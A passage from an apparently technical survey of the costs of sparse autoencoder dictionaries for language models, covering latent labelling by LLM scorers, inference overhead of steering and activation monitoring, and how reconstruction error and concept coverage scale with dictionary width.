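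Rare latents need more text. In a Gemma 2 9B dictionary with 131,000 latents, 30% were active fewer than 200 times in Paulo and colleagues' 10 million tokens, and 15% were never active. In a dictionary with 16,000 latents, only about 10% were active fewer than 200 times. Switching to a dataset closer to the SAE's training data cut the share of never-active latents in the larger dictionary from 15% to 1%. Processing a billion tokens for the million-latent dictionary would take about 12 chip-hours, or $23, much less than the next two stages would cost.

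### The price of a million labels

The basic formula is

$$\text{cost} = \text{latents} \times (\text{explanation tokens} + \text{scoring tokens}) \times \text{price per token}$$

Companies charge more for the tokens a model writes (output) than for those it reads (input), so the calculation has to price them separately. In a July 2024 announcement of its labelling pipeline, EleutherAI measured 963 input tokens and 30 output tokens per explanation. For scoring, Paulo and colleagues give token counts for two yes-or-no tests on 100 passages. In detection, the scorer decides whether each passage activates the latent. In fuzzing, some tokens in each passage are marked, and the scorer decides whether those are the tokens that activate the latent.

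The table combines these counts with late-2026 batch prices from Anthropic's *Pricing* page, which are half the normal rate and apply to work that can wait. Claude Haiku 5.5, a cheap model, costs $0.05 per million input tokens and $0.25 per million output tokens, while Claude Opus 5.5, a strong model, costs $2 and $10.

| Work for one million latents | Input tokens | Output tokens | Haiku 5.5 | Opus 5.5 |
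|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation | 0.96 billion | 30 million | $56 | $2,200 |
| Detection | 17.0 billion | 240 million | $910 | $36,400 |
| Fuzzing | 19.6 billion | 249 million | $1,040 | $41,700 |
| Total | 37.6 billion | 519 million | $2,000 | $80,300 |

Actual bills will differ, because models divide text into tokens differently and a model that reasons before answering generates many more tokens. Labelling can still cost more than training. At the $2 per chip-hour assumed earlier, harvesting activations and training the million-latent dictionary would cost about $1,200. Labelling Gemma Scope's 34 million latents, counting one dictionary per configuration, would cost about $68,000 with the cheap model, less than the estimated $90,000 for training the whole suite.

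Explanations account for less than 3% of the total cost, so a team could use Opus to write them and Haiku to score them for about $4,200. A strong model may not be necessary for either job. In Paulo and colleagues' tests, explanations by Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored little better than those by Llama 3.1 70B, and as scorers the two models gave similar detection and fuzzing scores. Smaller scorers gave lower scores, so dictionaries are best compared using the same scorer.

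Much of the scoring cost comes from repeating the instructions in every request. Each request contains only five passages, so the instructions make up about 70% of the input. Anthropic charges a tenth of the usual price for cached input to Haiku. If caching works for prompts of about 700 tokens, it would reduce the $2,000 total to about $830.

Published estimates can be lower because they include less scoring. EleutherAI put the cost of interpreting 1.5 million GPT-2 latents at $1,300 with Llama 3.1 or $8,500 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, compared with about $200,000 for earlier methods. Its token counts imply that the $1,300 and $8,500 figures include scoring on only five passages per latent, so each score could change only in steps of 20 percentage points. Paulo and colleagues also estimate that a million explanations cost $200 without scoring. That looks low, since each prompt includes 40 passages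 totaling 1,280 tokens. At the price implied by their scoring figures, those passages alone would cost over $400 for a million explanations.

### Simulation and its cheaper substitutes

Bills and colleagues scored explanations by simulation, in which a scorer uses the explanation to predict how strongly the neuron activates on each token. The score is the correlation between the predicted and true activations. Predicting one token at a time is very expensive. A faster version predicts all the tokens at once, but it needs the scorer's probabilities for the tokens in its prompt, which companies selling access to the strongest closed models don't provide.

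Paulo and colleagues compared the costs for 100 passages per latent. The correlations are rank correlations over 800 explanations.

| Test | Input tokens per latent | Cost per 100,000 latents | Correlation with simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation, one token at a time | 496,900 | $18,700 | – |
| Simulation, all at once | 104,900 | $3,600 | – |
| Fuzzing | 19,600 | $676 | 0.75 |
| Detection | 17,000 | $588 | 0.44 |
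| Embedding similarity | 4,000 | $50 | 0.28 |

The embedding test uses a small model to turn the explanation and each passage into vectors, then checks whether activating passages lie closer to the explanation than non-activating ones. The other prices are for Llama 70B.

Fuzzing scores agree best with simulation scores because both methods test which tokens activate the latent, whereas detection tests which kinds of passage activate it. Fuzzing and simulation scores can still differ widely. One latent, described as responding to web addresses with query parameters, scored 0.97 on fuzzing and 0.19 on simulation. The fuzzing scorer only had to recognise that the marked text was a web address, but the simulator had to predict which parts of the address activated the latent.

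Agreement with simulation is a weak standard. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) found high error rates even in the explanations that Bills and colleagues' method rated most confidently. Human ratings are a better check. Fuzzing had a correlation of 0.69 with them, simulation 0.60 and detection 0.59. Only 81 explanations had human ratings, so the ranking is uncertain, but there is no sign that simulation's higher cost makes its scores more accurate.

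### Why precision is expensive

An explanation can cover every passage that activates a latent and still be too broad. Gao and colleagues describe a case from the work on neurons, where one neuron was active at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". The explanation "stop" got a high simulation score, even though it would be wrong for most uses of the word. Measuring precision, the share of predicted activations that are real, requires testing many passages where the latent is inactive. Gao's team called this "extremely expensive" when GPT-4 does the simulation.

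They used an improved version of Neuron to Graph (N2G) instead, which needs no explainer or scorer:

1. The program takes up to 16 passages that activate the latent and finds the shortest ending of each that still activates it.
2. It replaces tokens in that ending with padding to see which ones matter, and turns the others into wildcards.
3. The resulting patterns are the explanation. The program checks them against other text to measure precision and recall, the share of real activations that the patterns predict.

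N2G is much cheaper but can express only simple token patterns. For a latent that seems to respond to pranks and puns, its patterns had a precision of 0.97 and a recall of 0.56. For another latent, whose examples are mostly strings of digits, both were close to 0.05.

Detection doesn't solve the problem, because it normally uses too few inactive passages. Suppose a latent is active in one passage in a thousand, and a scorer using its explanation marks 80% of the active passages and 5% of the inactive ones as active. Its average accuracy on the two groups is 87.5%, but in ordinary text, fewer than 2% of the passages it marks as active would activate the latent.

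Detecting errors that rare takes thousands of inactive passages per latent. At the token counts above, running detection on 5,000 passages for each of a million latents would cost about $45,000 with Haiku and $1.8 million with Opus. An embedding test could cover more text for less, because it embeds each passage once and compares it with every explanation, but its correlation with human ratings was only 0.32. Paulo and colleagues suggest choosing harder passages, such as those that activate a similar latent. Fewer passages might then be enough to expose a vague explanation.

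### High scores without reading the explanation

The way a test is built can also reveal the answers. In *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, Chen (2026) examined fuzzing results from Neuronpedia, a website that publishes explanations and scores for latents. Neuronpedia's program marked an average of 3.6 tokens in inactive passages but only 1.9 in active ones. Chen wrote a rule that ignores the explanation and counts the marks. Given the number of marks the program puts in inactive passages, the rule reached an accuracy of 0.969 on 500 GPT-2 latents, while the language models that read the explanations reached 0.838.

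The language models may not have relied on the marks. When Chen matched the number and positions of marks in active and inactive passages, Llama 3.1 70B's accuracy changed by only 0.001, and the difference between two Gemma Scope dictionaries hardly changed. Published rankings may therefore be right, but a high score alone is poor evidence that an explanation is good.

Simulation has a similar weakness. On 400 neurons from OpenAI's release, a predictor given only each passage's average activation scored 0.288, compared with 0.160 for GPT-4 using the explanations. Chen recommends reporting the best score a rule can get without the explanation. This adds almost nothing to the cost because it requires no language model calls.

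### Labelling fewer latents

Many projects don't need a label for every latent. An attribution graph can have hundreds of nodes, and explaining and scoring 500 latents with Opus would cost about $40. EleutherAI labelled only the latents in one published circuit, which a model used when classifying short biographies. The passages that activated one of these latents had no visible pattern, but the explainer worked out what the latent represents from a list of the words it promotes, such as "her" and "she". The program can compute that list from the latent's decoder vector and the language model's output matrix.

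A team can't search for a concept among latents it hasn't labelled. It can instead run passages that contain the concept through the model and label the latents they activate, but this works only if it thinks of suitable passages.

Comparing whole dictionaries requires scoring only a random sample of latents from each. In Paulo and colleagues' tests, the middle half of fuzzing scores lay between 0.67 and 0.86. With that spread, a sample of 500 latents gives a dictionary's average score to within about 0.012 and costs around $1 with Haiku. *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026) scored up to 100 latents in each group it compared. If its scores vary as much as Paulo's, differences of less than about 0.04 between groups of 100 could easily be due to chance.

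The choice of sample can also hide an effect. *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) studies Boltz-1, a model that predicts the structure of proteins and other molecules. An early comparison of stable and unstable latents found no difference in interpretability because the sample consisted of frequently active latents, almost none of which were clearly interpretable. The project then sampled 150 latents that were active less often, across three frequency bands.

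### Labels from weights

WeightLens, one of the two methods in *Circuit Insights*, labels transcoder latents without an explainer or a large text:

1. It compares the latent's encoder vector with the language model's vector for every token in the vocabulary, and keeps unusually strong matches as candidates.
2. It finds latents in earlier layers whose decoder vectors strongly match the encoder vector, and adds the tokens in their labels.
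3. It runs each candidate token through the model alone, and keeps those that activate the latent.

The second step can find tokens that the first misses. For a latent in layer 20 of Gemma 2 2B that responds to "all", the strongest direct matches were "Penh", "Gaulle" and "Permanente", none of which activates it. The second step found the right token through a latent in layer 18 that also responds to "all".

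WeightLens found labels for 58.8% of latents in GPT-2, 32.7% in Gemma 2 2B and 25.4% in Llama-3.2-1B. On most measures, these labels were about as good as those from activating passages, or better. But they were more likely to miss some of what activates a latent, because testing tokens alone can't reveal a dependence on context. The method also doesn't work directly on SAEs. Using it first on Gemma would cut the language-model bill by about a third. The remaining latents would be the hardest to explain, since ordinary descriptions of them were also poor.

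The paper's other method, CircuitLens, traces which earlier tokens caused each activation and shows the explainer only those tokens. This tracing takes about 8 GPU-hours per thousand latents, or $16,000 for a million at $2 per GPU-hour, excluding the cost of generating explanations. Also tracing each latent's effect on the next 15 output tokens raises the total to $40,000.

### Paying for better labels

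*Semantic Regexes* (Boggust, Ren and colleagues, 2025) replaces free prose with a structured language for describing latents. The descriptions were as accurate as prose but shorter and more consistent, so a program can compare them across a whole model. The shorter descriptions save little money because the explainer writes only about 30 tokens per latent anyway.

Using a smaller model as the scorer may save more. In Chen's tests on new passages, Llama 3.1 8B's simulations had a correlation of 0.194 with the true activations when the model was given the right explanation, and 0.019 when it was given one for another latent. This suggests that even an 8-billion-parameter model can make some use of an explanation. On the same passages, the correlations were 0.331 and 0.013 for Jev, a commercial model that chooses among fixed answers instead of writing text.

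The opposite approach is to spend more on each latent by using an agent. In *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents*, Marin-Llobet and Ferrando (2026) had an agent propose competing explanations and write prompts to test them, which gave better results than explanations written in one attempt. If an agent read 100,000 tokens for each latent, it would cost 40 cents per latent at the normal Opus 5.5 price, not counting output tokens. That is $200 for the 500 latents in a large attribution graph and $400,000 for a dictionary of a million.

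## What does a dictionary add to the cost of running a model?

Harvesting, training and labelling are done once, but a dictionary that steers or monitors a deployed model adds computation for every token the model processes. This can be a few thousand FLOPs or many times the model's own computation, depending on how much of the dictionary has to run.

### Steering, clamping, monitoring and replacing

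Steering means changing a model's activations in order to change its behaviour. The simplest method, which *Qwen-Scope* describes, adds a fixed multiple α of one latent's decoder vector v to the activation:

$$x' = x + \alpha v_i$$

A program can compute αv in advance, so adding it takes d additions per token and no encoder. For Gemma 2 9B that is 3,584 additions, compared with about 18.5 billion FLOPs for the model's forward pass.

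A fixed addition pushes every token equally, whether or not the latent is already active. Clamping instead sets the latent to a chosen value c:

$$x' = x + (c - z_i)\,v_i$$

The program must now compute the latent's current value z, which takes one dot product with its encoder vector and, for JumpReLU, a comparison with its threshold. The total is about 4d FLOPs. The rest of the activation is unchanged, including the part the dictionary fails to reconstruct.

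TopK makes clamping a latent harder, because computing that latent's activation requires every other latent's score. Dictionaries trained with BatchTopK usually switch to fixed thresholds after training, as Goodfire's *Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten* (2025) points out, and computing one latent's activation then requires only its own encoder vector.

Monitoring all the latents requires running the full encoder, which takes 2dn FLOPs per token. Replacing the activation with its reconstruction adds a sparse decode of 2dk FLOPs, requires keeping the decoder in memory, and makes the model's predictions somewhat worse.

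The usual alternative for monitoring is a linear probe, a classifier that takes a single dot product with the activation. The table compares the resources a dictionary and a probe use at one layer of Gemma 2 9B, with weights at 16 bits.

| Use | FLOPs per token | Weights in memory |
|---|---|---|
| Adding one decoder vector | 3,584 | 7 KB |
| Linear probe | 7,168 | 7 KB |
| Clamping one latent | about 14,000 | 14 KB |
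| Reading 16,384 latents | 117 million | 117 MB |
| Reading 1,048,576 latents | 7.5 billion | 7.5 GB |
| Replacing the activation, 1,048,576 latents, k = 100 | 7.5 billion | 15 GB |

An encoder with n latents does the same arithmetic as n linear probes. It increases the model's compute by a fraction dn/N, where d is the width of the activations and N is the model's parameter count. That is 0.6% for 16,384 latents and 41% for a million. With a dictionary at each of the 42 layers, the 16,384-latent encoders add 27% in total, and the million-latent encoders take 17 times as much compute as the model.

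### Prompts and generated text

Those percentages describe arithmetic, which limits speed when a model reads a prompt, but memory bandwidth is the limit when it generates text. The table gives times on the example chip from earlier, with a dictionary of a million latents:

| | Gemma 2 9B | Encoder |
|---|---|---|
| Reading a 1,000-token prompt | 46 ms | 19 ms |
| Generating 1,000 tokens for one user | 6.2 s | 2.5 s |

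The encoder adds about 41% to the time for both prompt processing and generation, because its weights and the model's have the same precision. But each generated token takes over 130 times as much encoder time as a prompt token. Precision also matters more during generation, where an encoder stored at 32 bits would take 5 seconds instead of 2.5, even if the arithmetic ran at the same speed.

Servers generate text for many users at once, so they can fetch the weights once per step for all of them. *Memory-Bound but Not Bandwidth-Limited* (2026) reports that going from one sequence to four on an H100 lengthened a step of Qwen-2.5-7B from 11.8 to 14.8 milliseconds, so throughput rose 3.2-fold. An encoder benefits in the same way. With 64 sequences, the 2.5 milliseconds it adds to each step come to 0.04 milliseconds of chip time per token, though each user still waits the full 2.5 milliseconds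 longer for every token.

At $2 per chip-hour, reading a million latents costs about $1.40 per million tokens generated for a single user, but only 1 cent per million prompt tokens. After 116 billion tokens, the encoder has used as much compute as it took to harvest the activations and train the dictionary, so even at the lower rate, reading the latents eventually costs more than making the dictionary.

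The dictionary also takes up memory that the server could use for its KV cache, which holds the attention data for every token of every active request. With less room for the cache, the server handles fewer requests at once, so each read of the weights serves fewer tokens. The latents' scores need memory too, unless the program works through the latents in blocks.

### Fitting a dictionary into an inference server

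Adding one vector per token should be almost free, but it can slow a model down severely if it interferes with the server's optimisations.

The main difficulty is the CUDA graph, a prerecorded sequence of GPU operations. Without one, the CPU has to launch each operation separately, and during generation many operations are so short that launching them takes a large share of the time. *CoRun* (2026) explains that a recording fixes the operations and their memory addresses. A steering step therefore runs only if it is in the recording. For the same reason, servers record graphs for a set of batch sizes and pad smaller batches to fit, for example running 31 tokens as 32.

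Researchers usually access activations through a hook, a function that runs whenever a chosen layer finishes. The sample code in *Detecting Safety Training Modification in Language Models via Activation Analysis* (2026) turns off CUDA graphs in the inference server vLLM so that its hook works. *vLLM Hook v1* (2026), which describes an IBM plug-in, says the standard vLLM package prevents the use of most steering methods that modify internal states.

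Merged batches are another obstacle, because a single array can hold tokens from one request to steer, one to monitor and one to leave alone. *OrigaMI* (Blum, Silberstein and David, 2026) describes a system, built on vLLM, that keeps a table with one bit for each combination of request and intervention. The table stays at a fixed address, so the server can update the bits between steps and the recorded operations can still look up which rows to change.

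Reusing cached prompts also complicates steering and monitoring. Steering changes the attention data that later layers store, so a steered request can't safely share a cached prompt with an unsteered one. OrigaMI does not yet support different interventions for requests that share a cached prompt. When the server reuses a cached prompt, it also skips computing that prompt's activations, so a monitor can't read them.

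When a model runs on several GPUs, each may hold only a partial result inside a layer. If eight GPUs each added the steering vector before summing their results, the sum would include the vector eight times. After the sum, every GPU has the full activation and can add the vector to its own copy. As in training, engineers can either copy a wide encoder to every GPU or divide its latents among them.

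### Live steering of Kimi K2

Goodfire faced these problems when it steered Kimi K2, after modifying the SGLang server to harvest the model's activations. Goodfire's Mark Bissell demonstrated the steering in *The First Mechanistic Interpretability Frontier Lab*, an episode of the Latent Space podcast. He asked the model, running on eight GPUs, to look for a bug in SGLang's code and then switched on latent 43205, which makes it write in Gen Z slang. The style of its reasoning and answers changed partway through the task, and it could still call tools.

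The demonstration shows that live steering works at a trillion parameters, but not how much overhead it adds. Bissell called the set-up "pretty fragile" and guessed that the change might take 15 seconds to appear, which is a delay before steering takes effect rather than a slowdown per token. Neither the episode nor Goodfire's write-up gives the generation speed with and without steering, the width of the dictionary, or whether the server added a fixed vector or clamped the latent. The write-up describes activations from one layer, while the episode's notes mention steering across several. Goodfire also doesn't say whether the steering server used CUDA graphs, which it had not used for harvesting.

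Steering with one vector takes 7,168 additions per layer, while the model uses about 64 billion FLOPs per token, so any large slowdown would have to come from the software. If Goodfire numbers its latents from zero, its dictionary has at least 43,206 of them, and running an encoder of that size would add about 1% to the model's compute. An encoder with a million latents would add 23%.

### Measured slowdowns from steering

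Blum and colleagues compared several ways of steering one layer of Llama-3.1-8B on A100 GPUs. The average time between tokens was 154% longer with NNsight and 443% longer with TransformerLens than with ordinary vLLM. Both are research libraries that run without CUDA graphs. Putting the same steering step inside the recorded CUDA graph added only 1.2%.

*EasySteer*, an earlier system built on vLLM, can take its steering vectors from published SAE latents. Xu, Mei and colleagues (2025) used it to steer all 28 layers of a 1.5-billion-parameter model and lost only 6.5 to 12.3% of batch throughput. But when Blum and colleagues ran it without CUDA graphs, four steering methods cut throughput by 56 to 82%.

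The choice of baseline probably explains much of the disagreement. Xu's team measured 68 tokens per second for a single unsteered request, about a third of what the GPU's memory bandwidth should allow for a model of that size. Their baseline may therefore also have run without CUDA graphs, which would hide the slowdown from disabling them. A later version of EasySteer can steer inside the graph, and its overhead in simple cases is close to OrigaMI's.

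Running an encoder and decoder takes longer than adding a vector, but reported overheads vary widely:

- *Dr. No* (2026) reports 1.0% more time and 0.5 GiB more memory for SAE steering of a vision-language model. The test used only ten multiple-choice questions.
- *Steering Without Breaking* (2026) reports 5 to 51% more time for diffusion language models, which refine a whole text over many steps. Adding a precomputed vector took almost no extra time.

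The 51% slowdown is for LLaDA, a model with about 8 billion parameters, with SAEs of 16,384 latents at four layers. Even with dense decoding, those SAEs should add only about 7% to the model's FLOPs, so most of the slowdown must come from launching extra operations, moving data or inefficient code.

### Measured slowdowns from monitoring

Blum and colleagues also measured SAEs that only read activations. One SAE increased the average time between tokens by 2.6 to 9.1% across four models, and five SAEs increased it by 13.5 to 42.8%. The paper doesn't give the SAEs' width, so we can't calculate the added time per latent.

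Its test of switching SAEs off measures the effects of compute and memory separately. Five SAEs on Llama-3.1-70B took up 11.5 gigabytes on each of four GPUs. Stopping their computation while leaving their memory reserved raised the rate of completed requests by 12%. Returning the memory to the KV cache raised it by another 20%, because the server could handle about 50 requests at once instead of 35. The requests were unusually long, with 6,000 input tokens and 6,000 output tokens, which makes cache space especially important.

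In *GateWatch*, Spanioli and David (2026) give the most direct comparison with linear probes. They ran 1,000 classifiers at a time alongside Gemma 2 9B in vLLM on one A100. Their own classifiers combine a few latents in a small logic circuit, such as "A or B, but not C", and load only the encoder vectors of those latents. The table shows the results for classifiers that read only the latest token.

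| Classifiers | Layers read | Weights | KV cache remaining | Throughput remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probes | 1 | 7 MiB | 99.9% | 98.1% |
| Full SAE, 16,384 latents | 1 | 115 MiB | 98.7% | 95.8% |
| Logic circuits | 1 | 26 MiB | 99.9% | 97.6% |
| Linear probes | 42 | 287 MiB | 99.4% | 95.2% |
| Full SAEs, 16,384 latents each | 42 | 4,709 MiB | 82.8% | 80.3% |
| Logic circuits | 42 | 30 MiB | 99.8% | 97.5% |

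Reading one layer with the full SAE made each token take about 4% longer, although the encoder adds only 0.6% to the FLOPs. Using linear probes alone made each token take about 2% longer, so some of the SAE's slowdown is the fixed overhead of running any monitor. With encoders at all 42 layers, each token took about 25% longer, close to the 27% expected from the weight count. Many of the classifiers in these tests had random weights or randomly chosen latents, so the tests can measure speed but not accuracy.

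How a program collects the activations also affects its speed. Just saving the activations of all 42 layers until the end of the forward pass cut throughput by 7.2%. Spanioli and David avoided this slowdown by updating each classifier as soon as its layer finished.

Linear probes were also more accurate, averaging 83.8% on layer 20 over 24 classification tasks, compared with 81.7% for a classifier using all of that layer's latents and 80.5% for the logic circuits. The circuits could use every layer and every token, and when restricted to the last token at layer 20, they averaged only 74.0%. The circuits' advantage is that a person can read the whole rule, provided the latents' labels are right.

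### A commercial monitor

Goodfire found the opposite ranking in its work for Rakuten, a Japanese technology company, on a system that detects names, addresses and other personal information in messages to Rakuten's AI agents. Classifiers using SAE latents generalized better from synthetic training examples to real messages than probes on raw activations did, and Rakuten deployed the SAE classifiers.

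The system reads activations from a second model, Llama 3.1 8B, which runs alongside the one answering the user. Its SAE has 32,768 latents, so the encoder takes less than 2% as many FLOPs as a full forward pass of Llama. Running the second model therefore adds far more to the cost than using latents instead of raw activations. Goodfire says the system costs 10 to 500 times less than asking a language model to judge each message with comparable accuracy. That comparison used 2025 models, with GPT-5 Mini at the low end and Claude Opus 4.1 at the high end. A fine-tuned classifier much smaller than Llama 3.1 8B matched the SAE system on one measure and beat it on another.

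### Running less of the dictionary

A team that knows which latents it wants to watch can discard the rest. With fixed thresholds, 100 latents at one layer of Gemma 2 9B need 0.7 megabytes and 0.7 million FLOPs per token, however wide the original dictionary was. Spanioli and David estimate that discarding unused latents would shrink a conventional SAE classifier, which uses 265 latents on average, from 113 to 1.8 MiB.

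The saving can disappear when many classifiers need different latents. In one test, 1,000 conventional SAE classifiers on one layer together used nearly the whole dictionary, so loading only the necessary encoder vectors saved nothing. Across 42 layers, this method cut the weights from 4,709 to 1,541 MiB, but throughput was still 15% below normal. The logic circuits stayed small because each used only about four latents.

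Discarding latents also removes the chance to notice something unexpected. A full dictionary can still serve as a second check on suspicious requests. Blum and colleagues cite Anthropic's tests of a similar arrangement, in which more elaborate probes run only when simpler ones raise suspicion. If a linear probe passes 1% of tokens to a million-latent encoder, the average extra compute falls from 41% to 0.4%. The encoder still occupies 7.5 gigabytes unless it runs on another machine or the server can reclaim that memory, as OrigaMI does.

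Loading dictionaries one at a time reduces memory use further. *HalluSAE* (2026) does this to study all 42 layers of Gemma 2 9B, using a dictionary of 131,072 latents for each layer, and keeps peak memory below 40 gigabytes per GPU. Loaded together, the encoders alone would take 39 gigabytes at 16 bits. Loading one at a time suits offline analysis, but a live server would have to reload every dictionary for each generated token.

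If nobody needs to stop an answer before the user sees it, a separate machine can monitor the finished text later. It has to run the model again up to the monitored layer, but it can process the tokens in parallel, as it would for a prompt. For the middle of Gemma 2 9B and a million latents, this takes about 0.04 milliseconds of chip time per token. Live monitoring takes 2.5 milliseconds per token divided by the number of sequences in the batch, so monitoring later takes less chip time when the batch has fewer than about 60 sequences.

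## What does a larger dictionary buy?

Widening a dictionary raises almost every cost described so far, usually at least in proportion to the number of latents. As the dictionary grows, reconstruction error falls slowly and rarer concepts get their own latents, but scores on standard classification tests barely change. The main reason to train a very wide dictionary is therefore to capture rare concepts.

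### Error falls slowly, towards a floor

Gao and colleagues fitted a formula to the error of their GPT-4 dictionaries at convergence:

$$L(n,k) = A(k)\,n^{-a(k)} + B(k)$$

L is the squared error divided by the error from always predicting the average activation. The first term shrinks as the width n grows, and the second is a floor that depends only on k, the number of active latents. In the published fit, the exponent a is 0.16 and the floor B is 0.20 for 32 active latents, while a is 0.22 and B is 0.18 for 128. Doubling the width removes only 11% of the error above the floor with 32 active latents and 14% with 128.

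For each dictionary, the table gives the error from this formula and the compute needed to train to convergence, which grows roughly as n^1.65.

| Latents | Relative training compute | Error, k = 32 | Error, k = 128 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16,384 | 1 | 51% | 43% |
| 131,072 | 31 | 42% | 34% |
| 1,048,576 | 950 | 36% | 28% |
| 16,777,216 | 93,000 | 30% | 23% |

The last row is an extrapolation, because OpenAI's dictionary of that width was not trained to convergence. Going from a million latents to 16 million takes almost 100 times the compute and lowers the error by five or six percentage points. Lowering the error by letting more latents be active takes much less compute. A dictionary of 131,072 latents with 128 active has a lower error than one of a million with 32 active, though a person then has four times as many latents to read for each token.

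The returns also shrink as language models grow. Within the GPT-4 family, error fell more slowly with width in the larger models.

Gao and colleagues had not expected a floor, since an unlimited number of latents could reconstruct any activation. They explain it by proposing that activations contain components with varying amounts of structure, some of them close to noise. When they trained dictionaries on random noise with 768 dimensions, the exponent was 0.04, compared with about 0.26 for GPT-2 small. At 0.04, doubling the width removes less than 3% of the error.

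The formula comes from a single layer, five-sixths of the way through GPT-4. *The Geometric Wall* (Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues, 2026) fitted similar curves to 844 Gemma Scope SAEs covering every layer of Gemma 2 2B and 9B. At five-sixths of the depth, the exponent was within about 0.03 of GPT-4's. But the exponent was near a peak there and lower in the middle layers, where teams often train their widest dictionaries, so OpenAI's formula may overstate how much width helps in those layers. Some of these SAEs were closer to convergence than others, which could also affect the exponents.

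Zaher and colleagues attribute the variation to the shape of the activations. If activations lie on a curved surface, a sum of a few fixed directions can only approximate them. To test this, they trained SAEs on 150 artificial surfaces. A surface's number of dimensions mostly determined how quickly error fell with width, and its curvature mostly determined how much error remained at the largest width, 4,096 latents. The SAEs reconstructed flat surfaces almost perfectly. In the Gemma models, the estimated error floors followed the same pattern, but only six layers had SAEs of enough different widths to estimate a floor.

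### GPT-4 with a tenth of its compute

Reconstruction error doesn't show how much the missing information affects the language model's predictions, so Gao and colleagues replaced GPT-4's activations at one layer with reconstructions from the 16-million-latent dictionary. The altered model's loss in predicting text matched that of a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's pretraining compute.

A more common measure compares the damage from the dictionary with the damage from setting the activations to zero. On that scale, the same dictionary scored 98.2%. Zeroing the residual stream ruins a model's predictions, so even a poor dictionary scores high.

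Losing 90% of the compute can reduce ability by less than 90%. If loss is proportional to compute to the power −0.05, for example, a model with a tenth of the compute has a loss only 12% higher. But developers pay for tenfold increases in compute to get improvements of that size, so the dictionary is still missing information that GPT-4 uses.

The 10% figure covers one layer and one dictionary, trained on passages of only 64 tokens. It doesn't show how much of the gap a wider dictionary would close. At fixed sparsity, the increase in the model's loss followed a power law in reconstruction error, so widening the dictionary should help, but slowly.

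### How rare a concept can be

Templeton and colleagues measured the benefit of width more directly, by checking which concepts had their own latents. They chose 100 to 200 chemical elements, cities, animals and foods from each category and counted how often each name appeared in text similar to the training data. To look for a latent, they proceeded as follows:

1. They gave Claude 3 Sonnet a prompt containing the concept and took the five most active latents on the last token.
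2. Claude wrote an explanation of each latent from the text that activated it.
3. A person judged whether any of the explanations specifically identified the concept.

The chance of finding a latent for a concept passed 50% when the concept's frequency was slightly below one divided by the number of live latents. For the three dictionaries, the thresholds were a little rarer than one occurrence per 1 million, 2.7 million and 12 million tokens. Rescaling the frequencies by the number of live latents made the three curves nearly coincide. The widest dictionary was 32 times as wide as the narrowest but reached concepts only about 12 times rarer, because many of its latents were dead.

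This rule implies a billion-latent dictionary for a one-in-a-billion concept. At Gemma 2 9B's model dimension, that dictionary would have 7.2 trillion weights for one layer, and its training state would fill about 1,400 GPUs with 80 gigabytes of memory each.

The dictionary would also need more training text. Templeton and colleagues suggest assuming that each latent needs a fixed number of examples, in which case the token budget grows in proportion to width. A concept that occurs once per billion tokens would appear 1,000 times in a trillion tokens. Dense training on that much text would use about 100 times the compute that Google used to train Gemma 2 9B and cost roughly $60 million at the earlier prices. Sparse kernels could reduce the cost to about $10 million. But 1,000 examples may be too few. In Gemma Scope's million-latent dictionaries, a concept at the corresponding threshold appears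 about 16,000 times during training, and matching that would multiply the cost by 16.

A reconstruction can include a concept that has no latent of its own. For example, latents for "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" would together identify New York City. Anthropic trained the dictionary and the language model on similar text, so it is unclear in which of the two training sets a concept has to be common to get its own latent. If it is the dictionary's, a team interested in a particular rare subject could train the dictionary on more text about it instead of paying for a billion latents.

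### Where additional latents go

The billion-latent estimate assumes that additional latents will continue to represent rarer concepts, but they may instead divide up common ones. In Anthropic's dictionaries, one latent for San Francisco at 1 million latents became two at 4 million and eleven at 34 million. The larger dictionaries also had latents for earthquakes that had no counterpart in the smallest.

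Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, worked out when each outcome should dominate. A feature manifold is a concept that varies continuously over several dimensions, such as a position on a circle. An SAE can keep lowering its loss by assigning latents to ever smaller arcs of the circle. If the concept is common, this may lower the loss more than learning a rare concept would.

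In their model, the frequency of the i-th most common concept falls as i to the power −(1 + α), and the loss on a concept with m latents falls as m to the power −β. If β is larger than α, the number of concepts found grows in proportion to the width n. If β is smaller, the number grows only as

$$n^{(1+\beta)/(1+\alpha)}$$

With α = 0.5 and β = 0.05, a dictionary with ten times as many latents represents only about five times as many concepts. In one simulation, most of the latents went to a single common manifold, and a dictionary of 100 million latents represented only 3 million concepts.

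Nobody knows the values of α and β for a language model. Michaud and colleagues trained SAEs on artificial spheres and found that some spheres could absorb over 10,000 latents. When the concept's intensity also varied, which they consider more realistic, the benefit of adding latents stopped at about two per dimension. They also found few near-parallel decoder vectors in Gemma Scope dictionaries for one layer, whereas large numbers of latents on one manifold should produce many. This evidence suggests the worst case is unlikely but doesn't rule it out.

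### Twelve dictionaries with nearly the same score

Tests of usefulness show much less benefit from width. chanind-goodfire trained twelve SAEs on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, with three widths and four token budgets, and scored them on the 113 classification tasks used in the precision comparison. Each classifier could use only one, two or five latents. Each table cell gives the average score, followed by the SAE's error on the unusually large activations at the start of a sequence divided by its error on ordinary tokens.

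| Latents | 114 million tokens | 227 million | 455 million | 909 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32,768 | 0.785; 8 | 0.786; 15 | 0.784; 33 | 0.785; 147 |
| 131,072 | 0.790; 20 | 0.784; 40 | 0.792; 51 | 0.778; 568 |
| 524,288 | 0.778; 270 | 0.780; 304 | 0.775; 5,508 | 0.781; 2,286 |

The scores differ by at most 0.017, while the smallest difference the test could reliably detect was 0.028. The grid therefore rules out a large benefit from width on these tasks, but not a small one. Ten of the twelve cells have only one training run. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* found the same set of tasks to be the most reliable benchmark, though it too separated variants of one design poorly.

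The token budgets also disadvantaged wide dictionaries. At 909 million tokens, the average latent in the widest SAE was active about 170,000 times, compared with roughly 1.6 million times in a million-latent Gemma Scope dictionary with 100 active latents per token. In the 16-million-latent run by Gao and colleagues, latents that matched known concepts began to develop only after about 10 billion tokens. These dictionaries differ in width and language model, but the comparison suggests that the runs in Goodfire's grid may have been too short to show the full benefit of width.

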